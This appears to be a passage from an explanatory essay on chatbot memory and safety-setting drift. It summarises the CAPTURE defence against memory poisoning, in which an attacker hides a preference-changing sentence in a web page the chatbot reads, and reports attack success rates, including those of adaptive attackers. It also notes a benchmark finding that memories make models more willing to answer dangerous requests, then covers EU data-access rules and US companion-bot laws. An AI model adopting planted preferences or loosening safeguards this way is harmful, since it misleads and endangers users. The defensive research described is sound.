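None of these responses helps much if a chatbot's memory contains things the user never meant. Suppose a chatbot has recorded that a user prefers mild stories, then reads a sentence saying she now likes graphic violence. She may have changed her mind, wanted gore for one story, or been sarcastic. An attacker could also have hidden the sentence in a web page the chatbot read, an attack called memory poisoning. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes a system built to tell these cases apart.

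Simple rules look at how long ago something last supported the old preference, or at whether the new claim came from the user or from a document. Hossain and colleagues prove that no rule using only these two clues can work well against an attacker who imitates them closely:

(planted claims accepted) + (genuine changes rejected) ≥ 1 − δ

Both terms are rates. δ measures how much the clues for genuine and planted claims still differ after the attacker has matched them as closely as possible. If δ is 0.2, a rule that accepts only 10 percent of planted claims must reject at least 70 percent of genuine ones.

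CAPTURE instead uses the interaction history. It can keep the old preference, add a new one, limit a preference to one context, replace it, set the new claim aside until there is more evidence, or ask the user. It asks when its uncertainty about which option is right is too high, at most about once every twelve interactions. A claim that is set aside can't affect answers, and it disappears after about two weeks without support.

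Memories also fade at different speeds. If nothing confirms a memory, its weight is multiplied by *e*^(−γ*t*) after *t* days, where γ is 0.01 for lasting preferences, 0.1 for those tied to a project or situation, and 0.5 for passing wishes. After two weeks, these keep 87, 25 and 0.1 percent of their weight, respectively. If CAPTURE correctly recorded a request for a gory Halloween story as a passing wish, the request would have practically no effect by mid-November.

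Hossain and colleagues tested CAPTURE on 480 simulated conversations from 96 users. The last column of the table shows the results against an attacker who knew how the system worked and searched for the wording most likely to get past it.

| Method | Planted claims that affected answers | Genuine changes followed | Jokes, typos and weak hints wrongly stored | Planted claims, adaptive attacker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
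| Favor recent statements | 51.6% | 85.7% | 41.2% | Not tested |
| Accept only the user's own messages | 20.0% | 74.1% | 19.6% | 22.1% |
| Standard neural network with the same training labels | 15.9% | 82.1% | 12.4% | 27.9% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 8.9% | 24.7% |

CAPTURE did well against ordinary attacks, but the standard network came fairly close, so much of the gain came from the training labels. Against the adaptive attacker, CAPTURE was no safer than a simple rule of accepting the user's own messages, but it still followed more genuine changes. When users pasted an attacker's text into the chat themselves, that rule let through 43.6 percent of the claims, compared with 17.5 percent for CAPTURE.

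The researchers also replayed the conversations of 40 real people who had used an assistant for two to three weeks. CAPTURE kept most of its advantage in answer quality over a system that replaces old preferences whenever new ones contradict them. But the researchers had planted the attacks themselves, and whenever CAPTURE asked a question, it got the correct answer from the participants' notes, while real users will sometimes answer carelessly.

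CAPTURE addresses a permissiveness ratchet only when it comes from errors in the system's estimate of the user's preferences. If a chatbot gradually gives someone a taste for gore, that taste is genuine, and CAPTURE is supposed to follow it. The tests covered preferences in general and didn't measure drift toward extreme content.

CAPTURE also has a fixed safety limit, τ, on the risk of an answer. It generates several answers and, among those within the limit, picks the one with the best balance of usefulness and risk. Memories can affect how useful an answer seems, but they can't change the limit. When Hossain and colleagues removed it, the share of genuine changes the system followed rose by 4 percentage points, but attacks on its safeguards succeeded three times as often. Even with the limit, 8 percent of those attacks succeeded, because the software that estimates risk makes mistakes.

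This separation is probably the most useful idea in CAPTURE for personal safety settings. PS-Bench found that harmless memories can make a model more willing to answer dangerous requests, and a floor that ignores memory shouldn't loosen in this way. But it also ignores memories that could protect someone, such as a history of self-harm. A company could let memory lower τ but never raise it, though this would lead to some needless caution.

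### What outside researchers can get

A company that profits from adaptation shouldn't be the only one to check it. Outside researchers can recruit a few thousand people, but they would struggle to find 25,600 per group and can't see the system's estimates. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers request data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

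The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain the two kinds of data access that Article 40 of the Act provides. Researchers who are independent of commercial interests can get data that is already public. To get non-public data, they must also belong to a research organization, study a risk covered by the Act and make their results freely available. A national regulator vets their application and normally decides within 80 working days whether to send the company a request. The risks covered include harm to minors and serious harm to a person's physical or mental well-being, so a study of drifting safety settings could plausibly qualify.

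This route has been open since October 29, 2025, but is still slow. By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, mostly for social media data, and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that the Commission found X in breach of the Act for limiting access to public data through restrictive eligibility rules, delayed reviews and tight quotas.

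The EU's Digital Services Act only partly covers chatbots. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional obligations (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, cites reporting that the designation does not cover most conversations. The Act should apply when a user asks for a list of candidates in a local election, but it may not apply to a conversation about whom to vote for. By the same reasoning, it could cover violent pictures that ChatGPT finds on the web but not a violent story that it writes.

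OpenAI must assess risks from its search service and "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see a case for counting the chat function as one of these systems, but think the question is still open. If regulators decide that it counts, vetted researchers could ask for data on chats and memories too.

Even then, Article 40 covers only data that a company holds, and the company can ask to change a request for data that doesn't exist. If OpenAI never recorded its estimates separately from its settings, researchers couldn't get them afterward. Article 40 also doesn't require a company to run an experiment, although researchers can ask for the results of those it has run. OpenAI could easily run one. ChatGPT's search function alone has 159.1 million users in the EU, and two groups of 25,600 would together be about 0.03 percent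 of them.

### Rules for companion chatbots

American states have gone further in regulating conversations, though mainly to protect minors and people in crisis. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares state laws on companion chatbots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten add protections for minors, which generally include reasonable measures to block sexually explicit content and prevent emotional manipulation.

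The main duties that Tobey and colleagues describe do not include measuring whether a user's content becomes more extreme. The closest duty is in Colorado, Georgia and Oregon, where companies must plan a stronger response for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. To detect repeated signs, a chatbot has to keep some record of what the user said before.

On September 10, 2026, California added a law that requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections for minors, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado* says that companies whose companion chatbots are available to children must also document their risk assessments, publish a child safety policy, and use default settings that only a parent can change. This parental lock should prevent a child's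 behavior from loosening the settings if the company has the child's age right, but it doesn't protect adults.

### The privacy cost of checking

The records needed to detect a ratchet also describe people's sexual interests, violent fantasies and worst moments. A leak could ruin someone's marriage or career, and users who know a company keeps such records may stop asking for help. Under the EU rules, vetted researchers need a legal basis for using personal data, and regulators can require them to work inside a secure system without taking copies. These restrictions protect the data from careless researchers, but the company still has to store it.

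The company could save only the date and level of each answer and delete the text. A record that a user received a story with level 7 violence on March 3 reveals much less than the story itself. But if the scale or the rating software was wrong, nobody could rate the deleted answers again. The company could keep the full text for a small number of volunteers, although they might not be typical users.

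Mitchell and colleagues suggest techniques such as local differential privacy, in which each person's device adds random errors before sending anything. For example, a device could report whether its owner has moved up two levels, but give the wrong answer a quarter of the time. The company couldn't be sure about anyone in particular but could still estimate the total. If the true share is *p*, the reported share is

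0.25 + 0.5*p*

A rise from 20 to 25 percent would then look like a rise from 35 to 37.5 percent. Detecting it would take about 5,800 people per group instead of 1,100, and detecting a rise from 20 to 21 percent would take about 143,000 per group. The largest companies could monitor groups that large, but a small chatbot maker or a university probably couldn't.

### What companies publish now

OpenAI's published Model Spec sets out the floor and the defaults, and the company has released test results for its safety summaries and counts of its referrals to law enforcement. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI has treated ChatGPT as a search engine in its Digital Services Act transparency reports since 2024. These documents cover rules, totals and test scores, and a company could publish all of them without knowing whether individual users' settings had loosened over the past year.

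Some of the state laws also require companies to post their crisis procedures online. The Digital Services Act requires designated services to publish a risk assessment and an independent audit report at least once a year. This requirement will soon apply to ChatGPT's search function. OpenAI could include results from a holdout group in its first assessment, but the general duty to assess risks doesn't specify that kind of evidence.
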